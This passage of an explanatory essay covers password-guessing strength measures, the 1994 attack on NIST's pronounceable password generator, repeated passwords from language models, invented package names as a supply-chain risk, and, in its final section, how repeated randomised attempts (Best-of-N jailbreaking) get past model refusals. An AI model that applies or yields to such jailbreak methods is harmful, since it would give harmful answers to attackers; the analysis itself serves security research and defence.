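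The attacker also still benefits from having many accounts to choose from. An attacker with one target exhausts the best bucket after 18 million computations and has to continue with less likely words, while an attacker with 100 targets can spend all 1.8 billion computations on words from the best bucket.

### How Sandia and NIST responded

Sandia's staff told Ganesan that the attack did not affect them because they used salting and worked behind a "secure fence". A barrier around the network makes it harder for outsiders to obtain the material needed for offline guessing, but it does not protect against someone inside the network. Sandia had also distributed the generator to others, who might not have had such a barrier. Ganesan and Davies advised against using any generator they had examined. They suggested switching to random passwords that were not pronounceable, or to software that rejects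 weak passwords, and promised a less vulnerable generator of their own.

Their employer, Bell Atlantic, had a commercial interest in such a replacement. *Programmed Computer for Generating Pronounceable Security Passwords* (Ganesan, 1998) traces the invention to a patent application filed on 25 October 1994, less than two weeks after the conference. The company held the patent, although the announcement had offered the software free to government bodies and educational institutions.

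NIST knew of the weakness by the time of the announcement and, according to Ganesan, intended to fix the standard. NIST's catalogue entry lists no revised edition before the standard's withdrawal on 19 October 2015, so it remained in force for 21 years after the attack became public. During that time, an agency head could grant an exception only if following the standard would harm the agency's work or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset.

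NIST withdrew the standard without mentioning the attack. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) says that all six were obsolete because they did not refer to current industry standards or federal specifications. NIST had asked for comments on the proposed withdrawals that January. The only reply came from an industry organisation and discussed a different standard, for encryption with keys held by third parties. Multicians' *Password Generator*, a 2025 web page that offers a generator modelled on Gasser's, notes that NIST withdrew the standard without replacing it and refers readers to the 1994 paper for the weakness.

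## Why was the number of possible passwords the wrong measure?

NIST described the strength of its eight-letter passwords by the number possible, 5.7 billion. That would have been enough if the generator had produced every password equally often, because all the usual measures of guessing difficulty are then equivalent. When some passwords are more likely than others, the measures differ, and each suits a different attacker.

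Researchers usually express these measures in bits. A password with a strength of 20 bits is as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely possibilities. Each additional bit doubles that number.

Suppose a generator has only 51 possible passwords, few enough to calculate every measure exactly. It produces one of them half the time and each of the other fifty 1% of the time.

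### Size, Shannon entropy and min-entropy

The size of the password space, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of passwords, N:

H₀ = log₂ N

The small generator has 51 possible passwords, or about 5.7 bits (log₂ 51). That many guesses would guarantee success, so the count matters if an attacker can make them all. This measure doesn't depend on how likely each password is, so it would still be 5.7 bits if the common password came up 99% of the time.

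Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, does use the probabilities. It takes the logarithm of one over each password's probability, multiplies it by that probability, and adds up the results:

H₁ = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + p_N log₂(1/p_N)

The small generator has a Shannon entropy of 3.8 bits. Bonneau explains in *The science of guessing* (2012) that this is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password if each question can cover a whole group of passwords. Someone could first ask whether the password is the common one and, if not, keep halving the other fifty, which would take about 3.9 questions on average. But an attacker can use a login screen or a stored hash to check only one complete password at a time, and so has to try the fifty one by one. A 2006 US government guideline nevertheless gave a rule of thumb for estimating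 a password's entropy from its length and the types of character in it.

Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the likeliest password, p₁:

H∞ = log₂(1/p₁)

The small generator has a min-entropy of 1 bit. Min-entropy measures an attacker's chance of success with a single guess. It is never higher than any of the other measures, so it is a cautious choice, but it depends only on the most likely password. If the generator had five billion rare passwords instead of fifty, its min-entropy would still be 1 bit, although an attacker whose first guess failed would have far more work to do.

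### The average number of guesses

An attacker who means to continue until the password turns up should try the likeliest password first and work down from there. The average number of guesses, known as *guesswork*, is each password's place in that order multiplied by its probability, added up over all the passwords:

E[G] = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + N × p_N

This comes to 13.75 guesses for the small generator, compared with 26 if all 51 passwords were equally likely.

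Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, a one-page paper from the same year as the attack on the federal standard, examined whether Shannon entropy determines this average. Massey proved that it sets a minimum. If the entropy is at least 2 bits, then

E[G] ≥ ¼ × 2^H₁ + 1

The minimum for the small generator is about 4.5 guesses, a third of the true average. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues later sharpened the inequality in *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (2021).

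Massey also showed that Shannon entropy sets no useful maximum on the average number of guesses needed to find a password. For example, a generator based on his construction might produce one password 99.9% of the time and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over 1,999,999 others. Its entropy is only 0.03 bits, yet finding a password takes 1,001 guesses on average.

Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, found a quantity that limits the average from both sides. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the probabilities, then

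S² / (1 + ln N) ≤ E[G] ≤ S²

For the small generator, the limits are 6.6 and 32.6 guesses. The logarithm of S² belongs to a family of measures called Rényi entropies, each with a number called its order. The size of the space has order 0, the logarithm of S² has order ½, Shannon entropy has order 1, and min-entropy is the limit as the order goes to infinity. The higher the order, the more weight the measure gives to the most likely passwords.

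Arikan's result is about a single password, but the 1994 attack targeted any of many accounts. *Multi-user guesswork and brute force security* (Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues, 2014) studies an attacker who wants any U out of V accounts. It counts each test of one word on one account, which measures the attacker's work when every account has its own salt. As passwords get longer, the average number of tests grows at a rate given by the Rényi entropy of order (V − U + 1)/(V − U + 2). The order is ½ for a single account and 96/97 for any five out of 100. When there are many more accounts than the attacker needs, the rate is therefore close to the Shannon entropy, though never below it.

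One of their examples uses 168-bit strings in which one of the two symbols has a probability of ¼. Their formula gives about 2¹⁵¹ guesses for a single account, and extra accounts can lower this towards about 2¹³⁶. If both symbols are equally likely, extra accounts don't change how fast the number of guesses grows with string length. These results are for long strings, so they are only a rough guide to eight-letter passwords.

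A few extremely long searches can also dominate the average number of guesses. In the example with an entropy of 0.03 bits, the first guess works 999 times out of 1,000, and the one failure accounts for almost all of the average of 1,001 guesses. Bonneau found the same effect in 32 million passwords that leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009. More than twenty users seemed to have chosen random 128-bit strings, and these accounts alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses. The same passwords provided only about 20 bits of security against an attacker who was satisfied with breaking into half the accounts.

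### Attackers who stop early

Most attackers make more than one guess but give up on the hardest accounts. Bonneau recommended measures that include the stopping point. The *success rate* is the chance of opening an account within β guesses, which is the combined probability of the β likeliest passwords:

λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

The *work factor* starts from the success rate an attacker wants, α, and gives the number of guesses it takes:

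μ(α) = the smallest j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j ≥ α

With the small generator, a 50% chance takes one guess, a 60% chance takes 11, and certainty takes 51. Bonneau took both measures from earlier work and added a third, *α-guesswork*, which allows for the guesses an attacker saves by stopping as soon as an account opens. If μ is the work factor for α, then

G(α) = (1 − λ(μ)) × μ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + μ × p_μ

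An attacker willing to make up to 11 guesses at the small generator's password makes only 5.55 on average, because the first guess so often works.

The number of guesses an attacker can make can even change which guess should come first. In an example by Christiansen and colleagues, one user's three possible passwords have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and another user's have 50%, 40% and 10%. An attacker with one guess should try the first user's likeliest password. With two guesses, the attacker should use both on the second user, which gives a 90% chance of opening the account, compared with 85% for the first user.

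To convert a success rate to bits, Bonneau divides the number of guesses by the chance of success and takes the logarithm, log₂(β/λ(β)). The search in the previous section, 18 million guesses for a 5% chance, is therefore as hard as guessing among 360 million equally likely passwords. For eight-letter words, the measures give:

| Measure | Attacker it describes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the password space | tries every password | 32.4 bits |
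| Success rate within 18 million guesses | stops with a 5% chance of success | 28.4 bits |
| Min-entropy | makes one guess | 25.4 bits |

The number of possible passwords overstates the protection by four bits against an attacker who can make 18 million guesses, and by seven bits against an attacker who can make only one guess.

The table's min-entropy comes from Gasser's calculation for the 1975 program, while its success rate comes from Ganesan and Davies's analysis of the slightly different federal version. Both figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because Gasser may have missed a more likely word and the 18 million words in the bucket are not necessarily the 18 million most likely.

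### Passwords that people choose

Bonneau applied these measures to the passwords of 69.3 million Yahoo! users, collected over 48 hours in May 2011. To protect the users, a server at Yahoo! hashed each password together with a secret value, which the company destroyed before the analysis. Bonneau could see how many people shared a password but not what it was. Passwords that appeared only once made up 42.5% of the sample, so a larger sample would have contained many new ones. Nobody could therefore estimate the size of the space or its Shannon entropy from the data, but it was easy to measure the common passwords, which are the ones that matter to an attacker who stops early.

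About 1.08% of users had the most common password, which gives a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. An attacker making ten guesses per account, which many login screens allow, would open about 1.8% of accounts, equivalent to a strength of 9.1 bits. Bonneau therefore estimated that user-chosen passwords provide under 10 bits of security against an online attacker who tries a few popular guesses on many accounts, and about 20 bits against an offline attacker who guesses in the best order and wants half of the accounts. Users who had stored a payment card avoided the weakest passwords more often but were no better protected against offline attacks. Yahoo! had placed few restrictions on passwords, and Bonneau notes that stricter rules might have produced stronger ones.

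*Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* supports the offline estimate.

This 2021 analysis found that an attacker who knows the distribution would crack between 61.76% and 77.72% of the Yahoo! passwords within about 67 million guesses. That is consistent with Bonneau's own estimates, which imply about 2.1 million guesses to crack half of the accounts and 106 million to crack three quarters.

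Ganesan warned in 1994 that, where the attack did the most damage, an organisation might have been much better off letting users choose their own passwords. Bonneau's figures suggest that generated passwords were safer, at least for eight-letter words. One Yahoo! user in 93 had the most common password, while the most likely word Gasser found comes up once in 46 million. An offline attacker making 18 million guesses per account would open more than half of the Yahoo! accounts, compared with 5% of accounts with passwords from the federal generator. The Yahoo! data is from 2011, but Bonneau found that it closely matched the results of a 1990 cracking study, which suggests that people's habits had changed little.

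### Searching in order and drawing at random

All of these measures assume an attacker who knows which passwords are likeliest and never repeats a guess. Other attackers can only draw at random, like someone who sends a language model the same prompt repeatedly. A password attacker of this kind might run a copy of the generator and try each password it produces, keeping no record of failures.

An attacker who tries the small generator's passwords in order, most likely first, succeeds on the first guess with probability 0.5. An attacker who draws passwords at random from a copy of the generator succeeds on the first draw only if it matches the user's password, which has a probability of 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255.

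The average number of guesses differs even more, at 13.75 for the ordered search and 51 for random draws. A password with probability p takes an average of 1/p random draws to appear, and the user has that password with probability p, so it adds p × 1/p = 1 to the average. The average for random draws therefore equals the number of possible passwords, however uneven their probabilities are. NIST's 5.7 billion was the right average for an attacker who runs the generator until it produces the user's password.

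With a limited budget, an uneven distribution helps an attacker who draws random passwords from the generator, but much less than it helps one who searches in order. Suppose that words are equally likely within each of Ganesan's r and t buckets, and equally likely outside them. Then 18 million random draws from the federal generator have about a 0.9% chance of including a given user's password, almost three times the 0.32% chance that an ordered search would have against an even generator. Searching the r bucket word by word raises the chance to 5%.

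Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues (2018), in *Why Botnets Work*, worked out how well random guessing can do. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, which may be unable to coordinate their guesses or control the order in which they arrive. The authors proved that drawing from the password distribution itself is not the best strategy for such guessers. To minimise the average, they should draw each password with a probability proportional to the square root of its own, which gives rare passwords more weight. The average is then exactly S², the upper limit in Arikan's inequality. For the small generator, the chances of success are:

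| Guesses | Search in order | Draws from the password distribution | Draws in proportion to square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 59% | 54.7% | 44.8% |
| 51 | 100% | 70.1% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Average number needed | 13.75 | 51 | 32.6 |

Drawing guesses in proportion to the square roots of the passwords' probabilities lowers the average number of guesses but does worse in a short search, because it makes the most common passwords less likely to be guessed. Salamatian and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 10,000 most common passwords from a sample of passwords leaked from Adobe. Guesses drawn from the original distribution did well in a short search but took 10,000 tries on average, compared with roughly 6,600 with square roots.

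Their main result is that, as passwords get longer, the number of guesses needed by the best random guessing grows at the same exponential rate as the number needed by a perfectly coordinated search in order of probability. For a space of N passwords, Arikan's inequality shows that the ordered search needs at least S²/(1 + ln N) guesses on average, so the best random guessing needs at most 1 + ln N times as many, or about 23 times as many for 5.7 billion passwords. A similar result holds for the chance of success within a fixed budget, although the best adjustment to the probabilities then depends on the budget.

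The proof assumes a single target account and fixed-length passwords with independent characters. The letters of a pronounceable password are not independent, but Salamatian and colleagues note that the result on the average extends to passwords in which each character depends on the one before. Their guessers also have to know the password distribution. *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute-Force Attacks* (Merhav and Cohen, 2018) removes that requirement with random strategies that achieve the best possible growth rate without being fitted to a particular distribution.

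## Has the same flaw returned, including in language models?

The federal standard was still in force when the security researcher Solar Designer found uneven output in pwgen, another program for pronounceable passwords. Pwgen, by the programmer Theodore Ts'o, joins short groups of letters into eight-character passwords such as "Vae0jexa". In *pwgen*, a message to two mailing lists, Solar Designer (2012) reported how quickly a cracking program recovered these passwords. He had sent Ts'o the results a year earlier and received no reply.

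### Pwgen's two weaknesses

Solar Designer took a million pwgen passwords, gave the cracking program statistics on which characters followed one another in them, and ran it against other passwords from the same generator:

| Time | Share of the nominal space searched | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.0008% | 6.0% |
| 1 hour | 0.025% | 19.5% |
| 20 hours | 0.5% | 39.1% |
| 5 days | 3.1% | 64.2% |

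The nominal space is all 62⁸ (about 218 trillion) eight-character strings of digits and upper- and lower-case letters, so the first row represents about 1.7 billion guesses. On a system with 100 pwgen users, an attacker making those guesses would open six accounts on average. The times are for a fast, unsalted Windows hash. Solar Designer estimated that with a slower salted hash, a two-minute attack would take two days for each salt.

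He first diagnosed an uneven distribution and guessed that it arose because pwgen's building blocks overlapped. If a generator's list contains "a", "e" and "ae", for example, the program can produce "ae" in two ways, and the probabilities of those two ways add up. This would be a different cause from the redrawing in the federal standard or the unequal templates in the Sandia generator.

Within hours he began to doubt part of this result. The nominal space includes a vast number of strings that pwgen never produces, so even a perfectly even generator could lose many passwords to a search of a tiny share of it. To separate the two effects, Solar Designer generated a billion passwords and found 697 million different ones. An even generator would repeat itself that often if it had about 1.3 billion possible passwords, 168,350 times fewer than the nominal space. For an even generator, however,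 samples of any size should point to the same total. Applying his method to each of his counts gives:

| Passwords generated | Different passwords | Size of an even generator with as many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 997,978 | 247 million |
| 10 million | 9,811,335 | 262 million |
| 100 million | 89,163,247 | 427 million |
| 1 billion | 697,066,573 | 1.3 billion |

The estimate rises with sample size because repeats in a small sample come mainly from the most common passwords, while a larger sample also includes rarer ones. Solar Designer concluded that pwgen probably had a small password space and certainly had an uneven distribution.

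The counts also suggest that the cracking test understated the danger. Its first 1.7 billion guesses recovered only 6% of the tested passwords, although the equivalent generator with even output would have only 1.3 billion possible passwords. Most of those guesses were probably strings that pwgen never produces, as Solar Designer suspected.

Pwgen's manual warned against using these passwords where an attacker could guess offline. Solar Designer had overlooked the warning. He accepted that it helped, but he thought users would take it to mean only that there were fewer possible passwords. The passwords resembled random strings and so looked "much stronger than they actually are". Their appearance could mislead users, as the large number in NIST's standard had misled its readers.

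### Passwords written by language models

Passwords from language models look stronger still. For Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, researchers at the security firm sent three models the request "Please generate a password", 50 times each, in separate conversations and at a temperature of 0.7. The counts for GPT-5.2 and Gemini below come from the lists Irregular printed, and those for GPT-5.2 cover only the first password in each reply:

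| Model | Different passwords in 50 replies | Commonest password | Commonest first letter | Estimated entropy | Entropy if truly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 times | G (26 times) | 27 bits | 98 bits |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | twice | v (44 times) | 20 bits | over 120 bits |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | no repeats | K or k (41 times) | no estimate | no estimate |

Claude's most common password was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, which made up 36% of the 50 replies. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. Even 24% is more than 20 times the share of Yahoo! users who had the most popular password in Bonneau's data.

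If 100 people had each obtained a password from Claude in exactly this way, a single guess per account would open about 36 accounts on average. The 1994 attack needed up to 18 million guesses to open five. But the most common password in this test may not be the most common elsewhere, because real users word their requests differently and Irregular reached Claude through a cloud service that leaves out the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its own apps.

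### Why they look random

Programs that rate passwords gave one of Claude's about 100 bits, and one estimated that cracking it would take centuries. These programs use only features of a single string, such as length, types of character and familiar words, so they can't detect that the same model gives the same string to many other people. Randomness is a property of the process that produced a password, and a password drawn by a fair process can look exactly like one that a model repeats a third of the time.

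A language model is trained to predict likely text, but a secure password generator has to make each character unpredictable. In the GPT-5.2 reply that Irregular analysed, the model gave "v" a probability of 46% as the first character. Most later characters were easier to guess than a coin flip, and one had a probability of 99.7%. None of the 50 Claude passwords repeats a character, which matches a common idea of what randomness looks like. A truly random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters would repeat at least one about 84% of the time.

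Irregular's entropy estimates still make the passwords look stronger than they are, for the reason given in the previous section. For Claude, the researchers added up the Shannon entropy of the characters at each position. This ignores how strongly each character depends on the ones before it, so it tends to overstate the total. More importantly, 27 bits would correspond to 134 million equally likely passwords, but one guess succeeds 36% of the time, so the min-entropy is only about 1.5 bits.

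The 20-bit estimate for GPT-5.2 comes from the token probabilities recorded for one password, so it covers only one of the sequences the model could have produced. With 2²⁰ equally likely passwords, the chance of any repeat in 50 replies would be about one in 860. One password appeared twice, which suggests that the most common ones are much more likely than the estimate implies. Gemini's 50 passwords were all different, which shows only that none is nearly as common as Claude's most frequent password.

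Other studies suggest the same conclusion but measure different things. Kaspersky (2025), a security company that sells a password manager, applied its own strength test to 1,000 passwords from language models. The test failed 33% of those from ChatGPT, 87% from Llama and 88% from DeepSeek. It rated each password separately, so it did not measure how often two users would receive the same one.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how evenly language models choose individual characters. The researchers asked each model for 1,000 random strings of 16 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. Every model used some characters, such as # and @, far too often and others hardly at all. The largest gap between a model's cumulative distribution over the characters and an even one averaged between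 8 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model. Strings built from unevenly chosen characters must be uneven too, but these figures don't measure how often a whole string repeats.

### Changing the temperature or the wording

A higher temperature should help, but providers limit how high a user can set it. At zero, all ten replies contained the same password. At 1.0, the highest setting for Claude, the most common password still came up twice in ten replies, a sample too small to show whether its share had fallen from 36%. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so it removes only the extra concentration that a lower setting adds.

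The wording of a request had a large effect on how coding agents, which are language models that can also run programs, produced passwords. When Irregular asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini-CLI to "generate" a password, they usually ran a standard tool that produces secure random characters. When asked to "suggest" one, they wrote it themselves. Irregular found no wording that made the models' own passwords safe.

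*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models could not reliably draw from simple distributions when they answered directly, and that they chose the number 42 too often. The most capable models did much better when they ran code or worked through the steps of a random-number algorithm. Such an algorithm always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. If the model picks the seed, it picks some seeds more often than others, so its outputs are uneven again.

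People may also use model-written passwords without knowing it. Irregular found that agents setting up a database sometimes wrote passwords into configuration files, even though the developer had never mentioned one. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of these passwords found dozens of matches. Defenders can look for the same patterns. In *The Bot Left a Fingerprint*, McDaniel examined whether defenders can detect such passwords and trace them to particular models.

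### Package names that do not exist

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can add a package to these registries under an unused name. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. If someone registers the invented name and uploads malicious code under it, a developer who follows the model's recommendation installs that code.

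In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on a wide range of programming questions. The 576,000 code samples led to 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% named packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award in 2025 at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference.

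To find out whether the inventions were chance errors, they took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times:

| Reappearances of the same name in ten reruns | Share of names |
|---|---|
| none | 39% |
| one | about 3% |
| two to nine | about 15% |
| ten | 43% |

If every name had a 50% chance of reappearing in each rerun, only about one in 1,000 would have come up all ten times. Many names must therefore be close to certain for their prompt, and many others must be rare. These shares apply only to prompts that had already produced an invented name, and selecting prompts this way favours the more frequent names.

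Changes to the decoder support this interpretation. Lower temperatures reduced the rate of invented package names, but restricting the decoder to the most likely tokens raised it by 1.16% on average. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) later tested eight models and found that 24.7% of Python package names were invented under normal sampling, and 19.3% when the decoder always took the most likely token. Many invented names are therefore among a model's most likely outputs.

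Leading models now invent fewer package names than the open models of 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reused Spracklen's prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the earlier commercial models. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study did not measure how often models repeat an invented name when a prompt is rerun.

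The five models produced 2,282 different invented names, and 104 of them came from all five. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. A small group of names would therefore cover a large part of the errors, although names that all five models share are bound to be more common than average. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

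### One name, many users

A package name that models repeatedly invent exposes many users at once, as the most likely passwords did in 1994. An attacker who registers the name doesn't have to choose victims in advance, because any developer who gets the name from a model and installs the package without checking can become one. One registration reaches all of these developers, much as one hash computation tested a guess against every account in an unsalted password file.

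As with the passwords, even a modest error rate is useful to an attacker if the errors are concentrated. If a model includes the same invented name in one of every 1,000 replies to a common question, and 10,000 developers ask that question, ten of them will receive the name on average. If the model spread the same errors evenly over 1,000 different names, each name would reach an average of 0.01 developers, and registering one would almost never achieve anything.

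In the 1994 attack, the attacker guessed passwords that users already had, whereas here the attacker's package must be in the registry before the model recommends its name. Developers also ask many different questions. The 104 shared names averaged only 26 mentions each in about 200,000 replies, so the exposure depends on how many people use the models.

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package in 2024 under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It received 30,000 downloads in three months, which suggests that the reach of such an attack can be considerable, although the download count doesn't show how many came from developers following a model's advice.

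Few people seem to have exploited these invented names so far. Churilov found that within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Registrations don't prove bad intent, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake during those months. Its names were registered no more often than the others, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect from the list being public.

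Registries limit the danger by refusing some names. Developers can check that a package exists, but that check fails once someone has registered the invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the suspect names its detector flagged already belonged to low-quality packages resembling well-known projects. Giving the model relevant information before it answers reduces the errors without relying on the developer. In the test of eight models, this lowered the share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%.

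## What does an attacker gain by asking a language model many times?

The passwords and package names in the previous section were useful to an attacker because models produced them often. But an attacker who repeats a request that a model normally refuses needs a reply that the model rarely gives, and can only keep sampling at random.

### The most that repetition can achieve

Drawing n times from a fixed distribution raises the chance of seeing a given kind of output at most n-fold. If each reply is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of n replies is harmful can't exceed np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This limit holds even if the replies are not independent. For independent replies, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the exact chance:

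| Chance of a harmful reply per attempt (p) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | 1% |

A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time is in the second row, so someone who can make a few thousand attempts will almost certainly get an answer. If p is one in a million, the same person is very unlikely to get one. A refusal rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts an attacker can make.

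The value of p is also hard to estimate from refusals. If a model refuses the same request 1,000 times in a row, p could still be 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 straight refusals would happen about 5% of the time. A single refusal is much weaker evidence that p is low.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of the harmful continuations within a limited tree of possible replies. Four models gave no harmful replies when the decoder always took the most likely token, but their probabilities of a harmful continuation of the original requests differed by two orders of magnitude. An attacker would need, on average, about a hundred times as many draws to get a harmful reply from the most resistant of the four as from the least resistant.

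### Ten thousand attempts at each request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, up to 10,000 times, with random surface changes each time. A language model graded the replies, and the researchers reviewed every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

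Every attempt drew its changes by the same random procedure. Each request therefore still had a single p, averaged over all the possible changes, and the n-fold limit applies to these attempts as well. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the results were:

| Attempts per request | Share of requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1, with the plain request | 0.6% |
| 100, with random changes | 41% |
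| 10,000, with random changes | 78% |

The 0.6% is one request out of 159. The difference between the first row and the others reflects changes in wording as well as repetition. Repeating the plain request achieved much less in the same study.

At least half of the requests succeeded on each of the eight models tested. The success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused every plain request when asked once. Within 7,200 attempts, the success rate ranged from 25% to 88% for requests given as images and from 59% to 87% for those given as speech, depending on the model.

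An attacker gains the most from the first attempts. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate reached 41% after 100 attempts, and the next 9,900 added only 37 percentage points. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The slow growth after the first hundred attempts is of more lasting interest, because repeated attempts at a single request would not produce that pattern.

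### Why the average grows so slowly

For a single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor each time, so it falls exponentially. With p at one in a hundred, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues saw nothing so steep when they averaged over all 159 requests. Their results followed a different formula for most models:

−log(ASR) = aN^−b

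ASR is the attack success rate at N attempts, the logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is near 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. The formula is a *power law*, so multiplying N by ten always divides the left side by 10^b.

Fitting the formula to the two percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes gives a b of about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts divides the left side of the formula by only 1.9. The fitted curve has a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues tested such extrapolations by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result after 10,000. For text requests, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest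 success rates.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the same data to find out how a power law could arise when each request should follow an exponential. They confirmed that each request did follow an exponential. The slow power-law growth appears only in the average across requests, because the requests differ so much in p.

Three requests are enough to show the effect. Suppose their values of p are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001:

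| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Average success | Success predicted from the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 9.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

After 100 attempts at each request, the average success rate is 55%. It would be 98% if every request had the average p of 3.7%. Most of that average comes from the first request, which has almost certainly succeeded by then, so further attempts at it add almost nothing. The third request has only a 1% chance of having succeeded.

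The average success rate keeps rising slowly as long as there is a harder request that has yet to succeed. With three requests, this slow growth ends soon after 10,000 attempts. By then only the hardest request is still likely to be unsuccessful, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rate therefore drops from 12% at 10,000 attempts to 0.0015% at 100,000.

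The slow growth can last much longer across a large set of requests if enough of them have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between zero and one. The average chance that n attempts all fail is then the integral of (1 − p)^n from zero to one. This equals 1/(n + 1), so b is one.

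A b of 0.28 requires many more hard requests. About half of the requests with a p below one in 1,000 must also have a p below one in 10,000, and about half of those must have a p below one in 100,000. An attacker who makes ten times as many attempts therefore succeeds on only about half of the remaining requests.

Llama 3 8B was the one exception to this pattern, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded on this model within the number of attempts allowed, so it lacked the tail of very hard requests that would have slowed the rise in average success.

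### Newer models

Tests of current models more often report the chance of success in one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests, gives these figures for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

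These attempts used jailbreaks, some spread over several messages, whereas the 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from plain requests, so the higher 1.4% does not show that models have become less safe.

The figures are also almost no help in predicting the effect of repetition. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each request, with an average p of 1.4%. If every request has the same p, 76% of them will succeed at least once. If 1.4% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 1.4%. Any rate in between is possible.

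Gray Swan also runs contests in which people try to break the safeguards of unnamed models. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, achieved at least one break. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of doing so. Many people may have sent only a few messages, but they probably also differed greatly in skill, which is another way for p to vary.

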